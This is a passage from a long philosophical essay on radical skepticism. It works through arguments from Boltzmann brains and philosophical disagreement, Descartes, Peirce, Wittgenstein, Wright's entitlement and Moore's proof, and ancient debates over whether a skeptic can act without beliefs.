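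If that alarming figure were correct, Ana would also have to doubt the physics behind it. The first premise is the obvious one to give up. Maggiani recommends treating the leading cosmological model as physicists treat quantum field theory, which works well in its own domain but breaks down at very short distances. Astronomers have evidence about some 13 billion years of history, but the argument works only if the universe lasts much longer than 10 to the power of 10⁶⁶ years. Ana can trust the model about those 13 billion years without trusting it about the far longer period.

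### The assumptions behind the Boltzmann case

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, try to show that nobody has a reason to accept the conclusion. Physicists know the laws of nature only from records of past experiments. If these records are reliable, physicists can infer the laws, but then Ana's memories are not the product of a chance fluctuation. If the records are unreliable, physicists have no grounds for believing the laws that make Boltzmann brains seem likely. The skeptic relies on what he learned from the records while rejecting the records themselves. Rovelli and Wolpert compare him to someone who convicts a man using one security video while hiding a second that clears him.

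This works against anyone who asserts that Ana is probably a Boltzmann brain. It is less effective against a *reductio*, in which the skeptic assumes that the records are reliable only to see what follows. Rovelli and Wolpert count the reliability of the records as part of the evidence, so no discovery could count against it. If Ana treated her barometer's reliability that way, no fault message could make her doubt it. Rovelli and Wolpert admit that trust in records is a guess, but they defend it because it leads to a coherent picture of the world that makes good predictions.

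*Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) treats the argument more formally and identifies a hidden choice in it about entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder. Boltzmann's theory treats both directions of time alike. If all one knows is that the entropy of the universe is low at some moment, one should expect it to be higher both later and *earlier*. But reliable memories require entropy to have been rising up to now.

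Whether Ana can trust her memories then depends on which moment she starts from. If she starts from the present, she should expect entropy to have been higher yesterday, which makes her apparent memories a product of chance. Most physicists start from the Big Bang, and on this assumption, known as the past hypothesis, entropy has been rising ever since and her memories are reliable. If she started from the year 1000, she would trust records of the last thousand years but nothing that seems older. Boltzmann's theory does not determine which moment to choose. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and the past hypothesis are formally alike, since each fixes the entropy at a single moment and leaves out other data.

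They think one should use all the data one considers reliable, which means fixing the entropy both now and at the Big Bang. For some values this rules out the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, but for others it oddly implies that entropy was falling in the very recent past. They offer no argument that records of the Big Bang are reliable, and say that physics cannot provide one because people must already assume this when they interpret their data.

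Wolpert and colleagues also point out that instability counts only against the argument for the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, not against the hypothesis itself. So it isn't evidence that Ana has a real past, but it does remove one reason to think she doesn't. That may be all she needs, since her trust in her memory never depended on an argument from cosmology.

### Disagreement among philosophers

The argument from disagreement is less sweeping, because it does not challenge Ana's beliefs about the weather. Liu (2025) gives a simple version in *Meta-Philosophical Skepticism, Self-Defeat and Pragmatic Justification*.

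1. Philosophers who are about equally able and well informed disagree widely about philosophical questions.
2. If they do, philosophers should suspend judgment on any given philosophical claim.
3. So philosophers should suspend judgment on every philosophical claim.

The first premise is plausible, but the second is itself a philosophical claim about which equally able philosophers disagree. By the argument's own standard, they should suspend judgment about it, and then they have no reason to accept the conclusion. Tamás Paár similarly objects that skepticism about all philosophy is itself a contested philosophical view. Liu finds the same problem in an argument from history. According to this argument, past philosophers often failed to foresee serious objections to their best theories, so present philosophers probably fail too and should suspend judgment. But the rule that one should suspend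 judgment in such cases may also face an unforeseen objection.

A skeptic could make an exception for a few basic principles about evidence and disagreement. Liu calls this ad hoc unless the skeptic can explain why philosophers are reliable about those principles and nothing else. Grundmann (2019), in *Why Disagreement-Based Skepticism cannot Escape the Challenge of Self-Defeat*, argues that even this limited skepticism undermines itself. To apply the argument to a topic such as free will, Ana must know that the people who disagree with her about it are as good at philosophy as she is. Grundmann thinks she can learn this only from their track records. To judge those records, she has to know the right answers to some philosophical questions, and the skeptic says she does not.

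The skeptic can support part of his case without track records. If a thousand philosophers split evenly over a yes-or-no question, 500 of them are wrong, even if we can't tell which. So being a philosopher does not by itself make someone likely to be right about that question. But any one of them may think that she has seen something the other side has missed, and to rule this out the skeptic must show that the two sides are equally good judges. He could point to their training and intelligence, but without relying on some philosophical answers, it is hard to show that these make people reliable about philosophy. Grundmann's objection is therefore strong against a demand to suspend judgment everywhere, but it does not show that Ana may ignore disagreement.

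Nathan Ballantyne suggests that the skeptic's principles might weaken confidence in themselves without destroying it. Liu replies that philosophical beliefs could then survive in the same weakened form. This is a problem for the skeptic, but reduced confidence in philosophical beliefs seems about right.

Liu's own defence of the skeptic rests on practical benefits. Suppose Sam says that the library opens at eight and Emma says nine. They are equally trustworthy, and nothing urgent depends on the answer. Suspending judgment is sensible, and a general rule of doing so in such cases saves people from hasty mistakes. People may also disagree about this rule, so it defeats itself in the same way as the second premise. Liu thinks people are still justified in following the rule because it helps them live well, and that a skeptic may hold his premises on the same grounds.

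But the library rule is useful because it tends to keep people from believing falsehoods, which anyone can confirm by going to the library and seeing when it opens. Nobody can similarly check that suspending judgment about free will prevents mistakes. And if practical benefits can justify a belief without good evidence, a philosopher whose life goes better because she believes in free will may keep that belief. The standard that lets the skeptic keep his premises therefore also lets his opponents keep many of their conclusions, and Liu accepts that some philosophical beliefs will survive for this reason.

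### Is there a stable view?

Plantinga considered a naturalist who replies that if he doubts his own mind, he should also doubt the argument that made him doubt it. He then has no reason for doubt and may trust his mind again. Plantinga answered that as soon as he does, the argument applies again. He suggested that after a few rounds of this, one might give up and join Hume "in a game of backgammon".

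Machuca sees the same loop in the rule that one should give equal weight to the opinions of equally good judges. Suppose Ana accepts this rule, but an equally good judge rejects it. She becomes less confident in the rule, which gives her less reason to defer to her critic. Her confidence then recovers, and she must defer again.

Loops like this can settle down. Suppose Ana's credence in the rule should be 0.5 if the rule is correct and 0.9 if it is not, and she averages these figures according to how likely she thinks the rule is. If she starts at 0.9, her credence moves to 0.54, then to about 0.68, then 0.63, and approaches 0.64, where averaging again would change nothing. Maurice's doubts about his arithmetic converged on a definite probability in a similar way. The example shows that applying a rule can lower a person's confidence in that rule without making her credence swing back and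 forth forever, though a skeptic may ask why Ana should average in this way.

Machuca argues for suspending judgment mainly by comparing the evolutionary argument with its mirror image. Someone can replace premise 3 with the claim that mostly true beliefs are more useful for survival than mostly false ones, and conclude that people are justified in trusting their minds. This argument is circular, because anyone who makes it must rely on their own mind to establish the facts about evolution. So a reflective person who accepts evolution seems to face a choice between an argument that defeats itself and one that assumes its conclusion. Machuca suggests that the fault may lie in reason, which undermines itself when people apply it strictly, and that those who accept the usual norms of rationality should suspend judgment about whether their minds are reliable. He offers this only as a possibility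 that nobody can dismiss out of hand. He says his own suspension of judgment is simply how he reacts to the arguments.

However, two bad arguments about a question do not always require suspending judgment. Suppose one engineer argues that a bridge is safe by assuming that it is, and another argues that it is unsafe using measurements he himself calls worthless. Ana still has whatever reasons she had before she met them. Machuca would ask what reasons she had for trusting her mind as a whole, since any reasons she gives will rely on it.

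Michael Bergmann, whom Machuca discusses, answers by comparing two imaginary people. Tom already has serious doubts about his senses, so an argument that relies on them cannot reassure him. Becky has no such doubts, and Bergmann thinks she has no reason to worry when she notices that her belief in her senses came from using them. Machuca replies that in his experience people in Becky's position often start to worry, and that she cannot dismiss the worry merely by calling radical skepticism implausible.

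Evidence can move Becky some way towards Tom. She may learn from her diary that she misremembers dates, or from an optician that she confuses certain colours. Each discovery gives her a good reason to trust one ability less, but she has to rely on other abilities to make it. If she came to distrust those too, she would have less and less reason to believe the diary and the optician, and so would lose her reasons for the earlier doubts. Evidence can therefore justify a great deal of distrust, but it cannot justify distrusting all her abilities, because she needs some of them to weigh the evidence.

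## Must something be left undoubted for doubt to make sense?

Ana has to trust some of her abilities in order to find fault with the others. Many philosophers think all doubt works this way, so that a person who tries to doubt everything either reaches something she cannot doubt or stops doubting altogether. The most famous attempt to test this is René Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641).

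### What Descartes could not doubt

Descartes wants to find something certain, so he sets aside every belief he can find any reason to doubt. He starts with the senses, which sometimes deceive him about tiny or distant things. This hardly seems a reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, but he has often dreamed of doing so while undressed in bed. Two and three make five even in a dream, but an all-powerful God could make him go wrong whenever he adds them. If something less powerful than God produced him, he thinks it even more likely that he is too imperfect ever to get things right.

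The last worry is harder to answer than the one about the senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a person who sees a straight stick look bent in water can correct the mistake, because she has learned from other experiences when not to trust her eyes. But if her whole mind may be defective, she cannot use one of its products to defend another.

Descartes still calls his old beliefs very probable, and much more reasonable to believe than to deny. Because he keeps returning to them out of habit, he decides to pretend for a while that they are false and that a cunning demon is deceiving him about everything. He then finds one belief that the demon cannot make false. If the demon is deceiving him, Descartes must exist, so "I am, I exist" is true whenever he says or thinks it. Philosophers call this the *cogito*, after the Latin for "I think, therefore I am", which he used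 elsewhere.

The *cogito* looks like a counterexample to universal skepticism, since Ana seems justified in believing that she exists whenever she thinks about it. A skeptic can reply that a belief may be bound to be true without being justified, as when someone accepts a theorem because of a coin toss. Unlike that person, Ana can see *why* her belief must be true. But seeing this takes a little reasoning, and Descartes supposed that he might go wrong even in counting the sides of a square. A skeptic who takes that supposition seriously can also doubt the step from thinking to existing. Still, it would be hard to find a belief with a stronger claim to be justified, and anyone who rejects this one is relying on a very high standard of justification.

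Very little follows from it. Descartes says that he is certain only of being a thinking thing, and only for as long as he is thinking. If Ana seems to see rain, she can be certain that she seems to see it, but not that there is any rain or that she has eyes. The physicist Georg Lichtenberg later suggested that even "I think" goes too far, and one should say only that there is thinking, as one says that there is lightning. To recover the rest of his beliefs, Descartes had to prove that a God exists who would not deceive him, and few philosophers now accept his proofs.

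### Doubting on paper

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that Descartes had never really doubted anything. In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), he argues that people have to begin philosophy with the beliefs they already have, because a rule cannot remove beliefs they have never thought to question. Anyone who follows Descartes's method will keep going until they have formally recovered every belief they formally gave up. Peirce compares this to travelling to Constantinople by way of the North Pole. People do come to doubt what they once believed, but they need a positive reason to do so.

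Peirce (1905), in *What Pragmatism Is*, asks whether writing down that you doubt something counts as doubting it. He thinks of a belief as a mostly unconscious habit that lasts until some surprise disturbs it. If Ana writes "I doubt that this floor will hold me" and then walks across the room, her habit of relying on the floor is undisturbed, so on his account she does not doubt it.

Peirce is probably right that Descartes's doubts were not sincere, but Descartes admits that he is pretending, and people can learn from pretending. An engineer who is sure a bolt is sound may still ask what would happen if it failed. David Hildebrand argues that Peirce soon began to move away from the view that inquiry has to start from genuine doubt.

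Peirce's objection also misses much of what a universal skeptic claims. The skeptic can say that nobody has a good reason to trust the floor without saying that anyone actually doubts it. Suspending judgment doesn't always require a positive reason, either. Nobody needs evidence that the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd before declining to believe that it is even. Peirce's rule is plausible for people deciding whether to give up a belief they already hold, but a skeptic will ask what entitled them to that belief in the first place.

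### Checking a thermometer

Ludwig Wittgenstein went further and argued that doubt *makes no sense* unless something else is certain. He did so in *On Certainty* (2025 edition), a selection from notebooks he kept from late 1949 until two days before his death in April 1951.

Suppose Ana's thermometer reads 8 °C on an afternoon when she is comfortable outdoors in a T-shirt. She suspects it is wrong because she trusts her sense of warmth. To check it, she puts it in a mixture of crushed ice and water, where it reads −12 °C, and concludes that it reads 12 degrees too low. To conclude this, she has to assume that melting ice is at 0 °C, that nobody has put salt in the water, and that she has read the scale correctly. If she doubted all of this as much as she doubts the thermometer, the reading of −12 °C would give her no more reason to blame the thermometer than to blame the ice.

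Wittgenstein wrote that "the game of doubting itself presupposes certainty". He compared the things people leave undoubted to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn.

Ana can go on to check her assumptions by tasting the water, looking up the melting point of ice, and asking her sister to read the scale, although each time she will rely on something else. Every check therefore takes something for granted, but it does not follow that all checks take the same thing for granted, just as every person has a mother but nobody is everybody's mother. The thermometer example leaves open the possibility that Ana might be able to check each of her beliefs in turn, provided that she never tries to check them all at once.

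Doubts of this ordinary kind can spread to many beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the film *The Truman Show*, in which a man gradually discovers that his home town is a television set and everyone he knows is an actor. He finds this out by noticing that some events happen too regularly, so he has to trust his eyes and memory while he gives up most of what he believed about his life.

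A universal skeptic tries to question everything at once. Wittgenstein is right that this cannot succeed if doubting means looking for a fault, but the skeptic may only be suspending judgment. If Ana suspended judgment about the thermometer, the ice and her eyesight together, she would have no reason to call the thermometer broken, but she would not need one, because she would have no view about whether it works.

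Wittgenstein also has an argument about meaning. If he wanted to doubt whether this was his hand, he asks, how could he avoid doubting whether the word "hand" has any meaning? Someone who doubted the meanings of all her words could not even state a doubt. Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard (2024), in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, disagree about how much such arguments achieve. In her half of the book, Moyal-Sharrock calls the fact that every doubt relies on some certainty a "knock-down objection" to radical skepticism. Pritchard replies in his that this does not help with skepticism as a paradox. In his view, Wittgenstein's answer to the paradox is instead that people can evaluate their beliefs only against a background of certainty, so the idea of evaluating all of them at once is confused. He may be right, but someone who finds that she can never evaluate her beliefs as a whole could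 as easily take this as bad news.

### Three different conclusions

People often confuse three claims: that we *do not* doubt certain things, that we *cannot* doubt them, and that we are *entitled* not to doubt them. A father whose son is on trial for theft might have no doubt that his son is innocent, and perhaps could not doubt it if he tried. His certainty may still be unreasonable, and his son may be guilty.

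Peirce's remarks about habit show at most that people do not doubt certain things. He adds that nobody can fairly blame a person for believing what she cannot help believing, which seems right about the father. But a belief can be blameless even if nothing supports it. Peirce also notes that "cannot" is ambiguous. Sometimes a person cannot do something only because nothing has prompted her to try, and sometimes the thing is impossible by its nature. People usually assume that their inability to doubt is of the second kind, but he allows that they may thoroughly disbelieve tomorrow what they cannot help believing today.

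The thermometer example supports the claim that nobody can carry out a check while doubting everything the check relies on. It does not show that people are entitled to rely on those things. Wright (2004) raises this difficulty in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*. If our basic assumptions are unavoidable but we have no reason to think them true, he asks, "isn't the sceptical point effectively taken?"

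Wright considers the reply that hinges are rules, and that rules do not need evidence. Suppose Ana counts thirteen satsumas and seven bananas in a bowl, and then counts twenty-one pieces of fruit altogether. She will decide that she miscounted, or that somebody added another satsuma, rather than conclude that 13 + 7 is sometimes 21. She uses the sum as a rule for judging what she sees, and would be no more likely to give it up if the same thing happened the next day.

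Wright objects that a rule can escape criticism only if the practice it belongs to has no purpose that a bad rule would defeat. Inquiry has such a purpose, which is to find out what is true. If the world had come into being five minutes ago, complete with fossils and old newspapers, historians would be following their usual rules and getting nearly everything wrong. The claim that the Earth has existed for many years is therefore true or false as well as being a rule. Fossils can be evidence for it only if one already takes them to be traces of a real past.

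### Entitlement without evidence

Wright's solution is that a person can have a right, which he calls an entitlement, to accept something without evidence for it. In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), he argues that the main skeptical arguments wrongly assume that only evidence can give anyone a warrant. Ana may trust that the world is older than five minutes because she has no reason to think otherwise and could not investigate the past at all without trusting this. She cannot opt out of thinking rationally, so she may accept what rational thinking requires. Wright concedes that her entitlement has no direct connection with how likely the claim is to be true.

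Most of the objections stem from that concession. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, asks whether an entitlement has anything to do with knowledge and truth, or only with what it is useful to accept. He investigates the reply that trust is a dominant strategy, meaning that it does at least as well as the alternatives whatever the facts are, and sometimes better. If Ana's senses are reliable, she will learn a great deal by trusting them. If they are unreliable, she will learn nothing either way, but trusting them will also give her many false beliefs that she would have avoided by suspending judgment. So trust is dominant only if having those false beliefs is no worse than suspending judgment.

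Another objection is that a belief cannot be more secure than the assumptions it rests on. *Epistemic entitlement and the leaching problem* defends a version of it. It can be raining only if there is a world outside Ana's mind, so her credence that it is raining should never exceed her credence that there is such a world. If a lack of evidence meant that her credence in the outside world should be only 0.6, her credence in rain should be no higher than 0.6, even in a downpour. Wright can say that trusting something differs from having a particular credence in it, but he then has to explain how Ana can be nearly certain that it is raining.

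*On Epistemic Alchemy* raises the opposite worry, that entitlement turns into justification too easily. If Ana merely trusts that there is an external world, she can become justified in believing that it is raining by looking out of the window. From this she can infer that there is an external world, so she now seems to have a justification for what she had only trusted before.

I think Wright explains why Ana is not careless when she relies on things she cannot check. This answers a skeptic who accuses her only of carelessness. But if the skeptic asks whether she has any reason to think her most basic assumptions are true, Wright answers that she may have none.

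### Trusting the senses

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, addressed people who trusted their reasoning but wanted an argument for trusting their senses. He asked why anyone should trust reason more than perception, when both "came out of the same shop". If the maker of Ana's mind gave her faulty eyes, he might well have given her faulty reason too. So it is arbitrary for her to trust an argument against her eyesight but not what she sees.

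One objection is that Ana could treat the two alike by trusting neither. Reid admitted that nobody could argue such a skeptic out of this position, and said the skeptic should be left to enjoy it. A less drastic objection is that the same workshop can make a good hammer and a bad saw. Ana may have specific reasons to trust her arithmetic more than her hearing. But she would have discovered such differences by using both abilities, so they do not support the blanket preference for reason that Reid was attacking.

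G. E. Moore offered a short proof of the external world in a 1939 lecture. He held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then held up the other and said "and here is another". He concluded that there are things outside the mind, since hands are such things. Moore said he knew his premises were true, although he could not prove them.

Wittgenstein thought that Moore was wrong to claim *knowledge* here. Normally a person is at least as certain of having two hands as of anything he could offer as evidence for it. Seeing his hand is evidence for a patient who wakes up after surgery on a badly injured hand and looks under the bandages to find out whether it is still there, but Moore in his lecture hall was not finding out whether he had hands.

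The usual objection to Moore's proof is that he must already trust his senses to use his hands as evidence. If so, his justification for the premises would not transmit to the conclusion, just as one could not prove that a man has a mind from the fact that he hopes for a phone call. Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, notes that few philosophers still expect justification always to transmit. Moore's defenders reply that he needs only to have *no reason to distrust* his senses, not a prior reason to trust them. On that view, his hands do support his conclusion, but they will not persuade anyone who already doubts their senses.

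Michael Huemer has turned this defence into a general principle, which he calls phenomenal conservatism. If something seems true to a person, and she has no grounds for doubting it, she has at least some justification for believing it. Ana does not first need to show that appearances are reliable. Huemer also argues that denying the principle is self-defeating. People reject it because some objection seems right to them, so if appearances cannot justify anything, they are not justified in rejecting it.

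The leading objection concerns appearances with a bad origin. In an example of Susanna Siegel's, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her, and this belief makes his neutral face look angry to her. Huemer's principle implies that she now has more reason to think he is angry, even though his face looks angry only because she already believed he was. Huemer can reply that Jill is being reasonable as long as she is unaware of her belief's influence. This is fairly plausible as a claim about what it is sensible for her to think, but much less plausible as a claim that her evidence has improved.

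Huemer's charge of self-defeat also doesn't apply to every critic of his principle. A critic can hold that only some appearances justify beliefs, such as what seems true after careful reflection, and reject the principle on the basis of one of those. The charge does apply to a universal skeptic, who thinks that no appearance justifies anything, but that skeptic has already admitted that his own view is unjustified.

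### Could nearly all our beliefs be false?

Donald Davidson tried to show that a person's beliefs about the world could not be mostly false. Imagine that Ana visits a country whose language she does not speak, and a man there says "plim" whenever it rains. She will take "plim" to mean that it is raining. She could suppose that it means "it is snowing" and that he is always mistaken, but nothing about him would support that translation. Davidson thought that in such simple cases, the usual cause of a belief helps determine what the belief is about. If he is right, nobody's beliefs about the world could be mostly false, because they would then be about something else.

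Hilary Putnam argued along similar lines in 1981 that a brain that had always been in a vat could not think that it was in one. If an ant crawling across the sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill, it has not drawn Churchill, because it has never had anything to do with him. Likewise, the brain has never had the right sort of contact with vats for its word "vat" to refer to them. So if it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is not thinking that it is in a vat, and what it thinks is false.

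But if someone had kidnapped Ana last night and put her brain in a vat, her words would still have their old meanings, and most of her beliefs about her present surroundings would be false. And a brain that had always been in a vat could go through Putnam's argument in the same words as Ana and, while still in the vat, reach a conclusion that was true in its own language.

Philosophers call arguments of this kind transcendental, a term from Immanuel Kant. Someone making such an argument starts from something the skeptic has to accept, such as that people have thoughts or speak a language, and claims that this would be impossible unless something else were true. Kant argued, for instance, that people could not be aware of the order of their own experiences unless they perceived lasting objects in space.

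Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that such arguments show only what people must believe. Perhaps Ana could not keep track of her experiences unless she *believed* in lasting objects, but it does not follow that there are any. To close this gap, one would need a further principle, such as that a claim is meaningless unless people can find out whether it is true. But one could dismiss the skeptic with that principle alone, so the rest of the argument would be unnecessary.

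Stroud later made a similar reply to Davidson. Ana decides that the man who says "plim" is right about the rain because she believes that it is raining. She has to find him mostly right by her own standards, but they could both be wrong. Davidson tried to answer this by imagining an interpreter who knew everything and would also have to find people mostly right to understand them. But he would need to show that such an interpreter *could* understand us. Stroud's objection applies less well to Putnam, whose conclusion is about which thoughts can be true, not what anyone must believe. Putnam's argument depends instead on a theory of how words get their meaning, which a universal skeptic will ask him to justify.

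### Using reason to assess reason

Defending a theory of meaning requires reasoning, and so does asking whether reasoning is reliable. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, argues that people should reason openly in such cases. He holds that no assumption is exempt from examination, not even the assumption that one's brain works, but that one can examine assumptions only with the brain one has.

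One of his examples shows why data alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose Ana draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If the urn's maker set the chance of drawing red by picking at random from all the values between 0 and 1, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn instead started with ten red and ten white balls, and Ana does not put back the ones she draws, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. The same draws therefore make red less likely than white on the first assumption and more likely on the second.

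Yudkowsky accepts that his defense of his basic assumptions is eventually circular. He expects the future to resemble the past because that has worked so far, and he can explain why it has worked using theories he reached in the same way. He denies that this is as bad as a sheet of paper on which someone has written "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams". Nobody can explain how writing those words would make the sheet match the world, whereas natural selection would have removed creatures whose expectations were hopelessly wrong.

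When Ana asks a crystal ball whether it is reliable, it displays "yes". If a worthless ball would be just as likely to display "yes" as a reliable one, the answer is no evidence that the ball is reliable. If her credence in the ball was 0.01 before, it should still be 0.01. By contrast, when she checks her arithmetic by adding the numbers in a different order, the result could go against her. Suppose a careful adder gets matching totals 98 per cent of the time and a careless one 20 per cent. If Ana begins with a credence of 0.5 that she is careful, and her totals match, her credence should rise to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.2), or about 0.83.

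So a check that might have failed differs from one that could not. But Ana used reasoning to see the difference, and not every bad circular argument is as easy to expose as the crystal ball's. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If someone asks why they keep using a rule that always fails, they answer that it has never worked before. Their check could have failed too, since by their own rule a long run of success would have been a reason to abandon it. They and Ana can agree about the whole record of past predictions and still draw opposite conclusions from it.

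Yudkowsky does not claim to have an argument that would convert these creatures. He says that no argument could persuade a rock either, and that he aims to get as near the truth as he can with the mind he has. This is sensible advice, but it will not satisfy a skeptic who wants to know why Ana should trust her own circle over theirs. She can, however, use her reasoning to discover that she judges probabilities badly or makes more mistakes when she is tired, and correct for it. The owner of a crystal ball who consulted only the ball would never discover such faults.

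## Can anyone act without beliefs?

A skeptic still has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and the choice may look like evidence of a belief. Aristotle thought that what people pursue and avoid shows that they have beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared a person who believes nothing to a plant. Later opponents of the skeptics, above all the Stoics, developed a similar point into the inactivity objection (*apraxia* in Greek), the best-known ancient argument against skepticism.

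### The Stoic premises

The objection runs as follows.

1. Nobody acts without assenting to an impression that something is to be done.
2. Anyone who assents to an impression believes that it is true.
3. So nobody acts without believing something. (From 1 and 2.)
4. So a person who believes nothing does nothing, and a person who does anything is not a complete skeptic.

The first two premises come from Stoic psychology. Suppose Ana is hungry and sees an apple. She has the impression that the apple is to be eaten. The Stoics thought she could either assent to this impression, which means holding it to be true, or refuse it. *Scepticism and action* (2010) explains that they identified this assent with the impulse to act, so if Ana assents, she will eat the apple unless something outside her prevents it. They insisted on assent partly because they wanted actions to be up to the person, and they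 thought Ana could control her response to the apple even though she could not control how it strikes her.

Most people would say that Ana takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and thinks it may rain. A skeptic need not accept that people act from a desire and a belief together, but if he takes an umbrella too, he has to explain why without saying he believes it may rain.

### The reasonable and the persuasive

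Arcesilaus, who became head of the Academy in the 260s BCE, denied premise 1 and held that an impression and an impulse are enough for action. Frede (1987), in *The Skeptic's Beliefs*, illustrates the idea with a hungry man who gets his favourite food. It is hard to see why he would also need to judge that it really is his favourite food before eating it.

The Stoics complained that this reduces human action to the behaviour of animals or the growth of plants. Ana would also be stuck if every impression produced an impulse, since the apple may look good to her and also look like the one her sister was saving. Arcesilaus therefore added that a skeptic goes by what is reasonable. But if Ana leaves the apple because that is more reasonable, she seems to believe that it is. Arcesilaus could reply that it only strikes her that way. However, he appealed to what is reasonable to explain how she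 chooses among her impressions, and adding another impression does not obviously explain that.

Frede doubts that Arcesilaus wanted to establish that people can act without beliefs, since doing so would be dogmatic. He thinks Arcesilaus argued for this only to balance the Stoics' argument for the opposite. This reading makes Arcesilaus consistent but doesn't explain his behaviour.

Carneades, the Academy's leading skeptic about a century later, gave a more detailed account. He said that a skeptic follows persuasive impressions and demands more of them when more is at stake. On a matter of some importance, a persuasive impression is enough. On a more important one, the impression must also fit with those around it. Where happiness is at stake, the skeptic must also examine all these impressions closely and still find the first one persuasive. For example, a man looking for a rope in a dark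 room sees something coiled on the floor. It looks like a rope, but snakes coil too, so he looks closely and prods it with a stick before he picks it up.

This is good advice, but it is hard to make sense of without crediting the man with some confidence. He prods the coil because he thinks it might be a snake, and he stops when he no longer thinks so. Carneades called this attitude approval, to distinguish it from the Stoics' assent. His students disagreed about whether approval was a kind of belief.

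Carneades pointed out that mad people act on their impressions as readily as anyone else. This is evidence against the Stoic view that impressions that guarantee their own truth have a special role in action. It doesn't show that anyone can act without beliefs, because a man who runs from imaginary soldiers presumably believes they are there.

### Sextus's four guides

Sextus Empiricus says that skeptics live without beliefs by following appearances, since they cannot be wholly inactive. He divides the ordinary life they follow into four parts. First, they are naturally able to perceive and think. Second, their feelings compel them, as when hunger makes them eat and thirst makes them drink. Third, they follow inherited laws and customs, so they accept piety as good and impiety as bad. Fourth, they practise the arts and crafts they have learned.

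Sextus's opponents tried to show that this is not enough by imagining a tyrant who orders a skeptic to do something unspeakable. Grgić (2016), *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*, gives the example of killing one's parents. The opponents argued that whether the skeptic obeys to avoid torture or refuses and accepts death, he has chosen one thing as better than another. Sextus answers that the skeptic will perhaps choose according to the laws and customs he grew up with. He adds that the skeptic will bear the situation more easily than a dogmatist would, because he has no further opinion about how bad it is.

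Grgić sees two difficulties in this reply. A person who cannot help feeling hot may still stay where she is, so assenting to the feeling does not explain why she moves into the shade. The four guides can also conflict. Sextus does not say how the skeptic decides which appearance to follow when custom inclines him to spare his parents but fear inclines him to obey.

Grgić's own solution is that skeptics decline to describe their actions in terms of belief. Whether they have beliefs is a question about something non-evident, so they would no more answer yes than no. This is consistent, but it only excuses the skeptic from answering. Someone who watches him cross the road can still judge whether he has beliefs.

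### What does Sextus give up?

Scholars disagree about how much belief Sextus was trying to live without. Burnyeat argues in *Can the Sceptic Live His Scepticism?* (1980; Portuguese translation 2009) that he was trying to live without any. On his reading, when Greek skeptics spoke of truth, they meant truth about how things really are, as opposed to how they appear. To believe something is to accept it as true, so a report of how things appear does not express a belief, and anyone who suspends judgment about how things really are has no beliefs left.

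Burnyeat thinks nobody could live without beliefs, and Hauptli (2005) sets out his argument in order to answer it. Following appearances may explain the skeptic's everyday behaviour, such as eating or crossing roads. But the skeptic also concludes, after much argument, that the opposing claims on a question are equally strong. Burnyeat says that accepting a conclusion because of an argument is hardly different from believing it for that reason. He adds that someone torn between two claims should feel anxious, and can be at peace only if he is satisfied that no answer is coming, which sounds like another belief.

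Hauptli replies that the skeptic may be recording how the arguments strike him, as a chronicler records events. On this view, the record causes him to suspend judgment, but he draws no conclusion from it. Something similar does happen when a person finds that one of Zeno's arguments against motion looks sound and yet doesn't believe its conclusion. However, her belief that things move keeps her from accepting it. The skeptic has no such belief. To avoid believing that the arguments are balanced, he would need an equally persuasive case that they are *not*, and then another such case about that one. This is possible, but no one has described a person who does it.

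Frede thinks Sextus never tried to give up ordinary beliefs. Suppose a wine tastes sweet to Ana. If someone points out that she has just eaten something sour, she may stop believing that the wine is sweet. If a chemist tells her that in reality there is no sweetness in wine, only compounds, she may accept this and still think the wine is sweet. Frede thinks the skeptic suspends judgment only on questions like the chemist's, about the true nature of things so far as reason can determine it. If Ana asks someone who has just come in from outside whether it is still raining, he may say yes without hesitating. Frede says this is enough for him to count as believing it, and that a skeptic would answer the same way.

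Katja Vogt objects to Frede, observing that Sextus's most important replies to his critics appeal to assent to appearances, not to different kinds of belief. Roberto de Sá Pereira (2022), in *Neo-Pyrrhonism: A New Reading of Pyrrhonian Acceptance*, argues that there is no principled line between the beliefs Frede's skeptic keeps and those he drops. On one version of Frede's view, whether a skeptic can keep a belief depends on how he came by it. Most people have to work out that 2,346 times 7 is 16,422, but a mathematical savant may see it at once. It would be odd if skepticism required everyone except the savant to suspend judgment about it.

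Barnes (1982), in *The Beliefs of a Pyrrhonist*, calls a skeptic with no beliefs "rustic" and one who gives up only philosophical and scientific beliefs "urbane", adapting a term from the physician Galen. He finds Sextus's *Outlines* mainly rustic, with some urbane passages. Although the belief that the bath water is tepid is not itself a theory, Barnes argues that to judge the water tepid, one needs a criterion for telling true appearances from false ones, and the claim that such a criterion exists is the kind of theory Sextus rejects. Sextus may well have reasoned this way, but the argument is not strong, because a child can judge that her bath is cold without a view about criteria of truth.

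Barnes ends by suggesting that the question has no general answer, because how much a skeptic believes depends on what was troubling him. Sextus says that he wants to cure people of dogmatism, and he compares his arguments to medicine, which a doctor prescribes in different doses for different patients. A man who lies awake wondering whether he will survive his own death may need arguments on both sides until he stops trying to decide, while someone who has never worried about it needs none.

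### A cliff edge and a prescription

Diogenes Laertius repeats a story that Pyrrho took no precautions against carts, dogs or precipices, and that his friends had to keep him from harm. Aenesidemus, who revived Pyrrhonism in the first century BCE, denied that Pyrrho had been so foolish. Even if the story is true, it does little to show that a person can live without beliefs, since Pyrrho would have relied on his friends' beliefs about what was dangerous.

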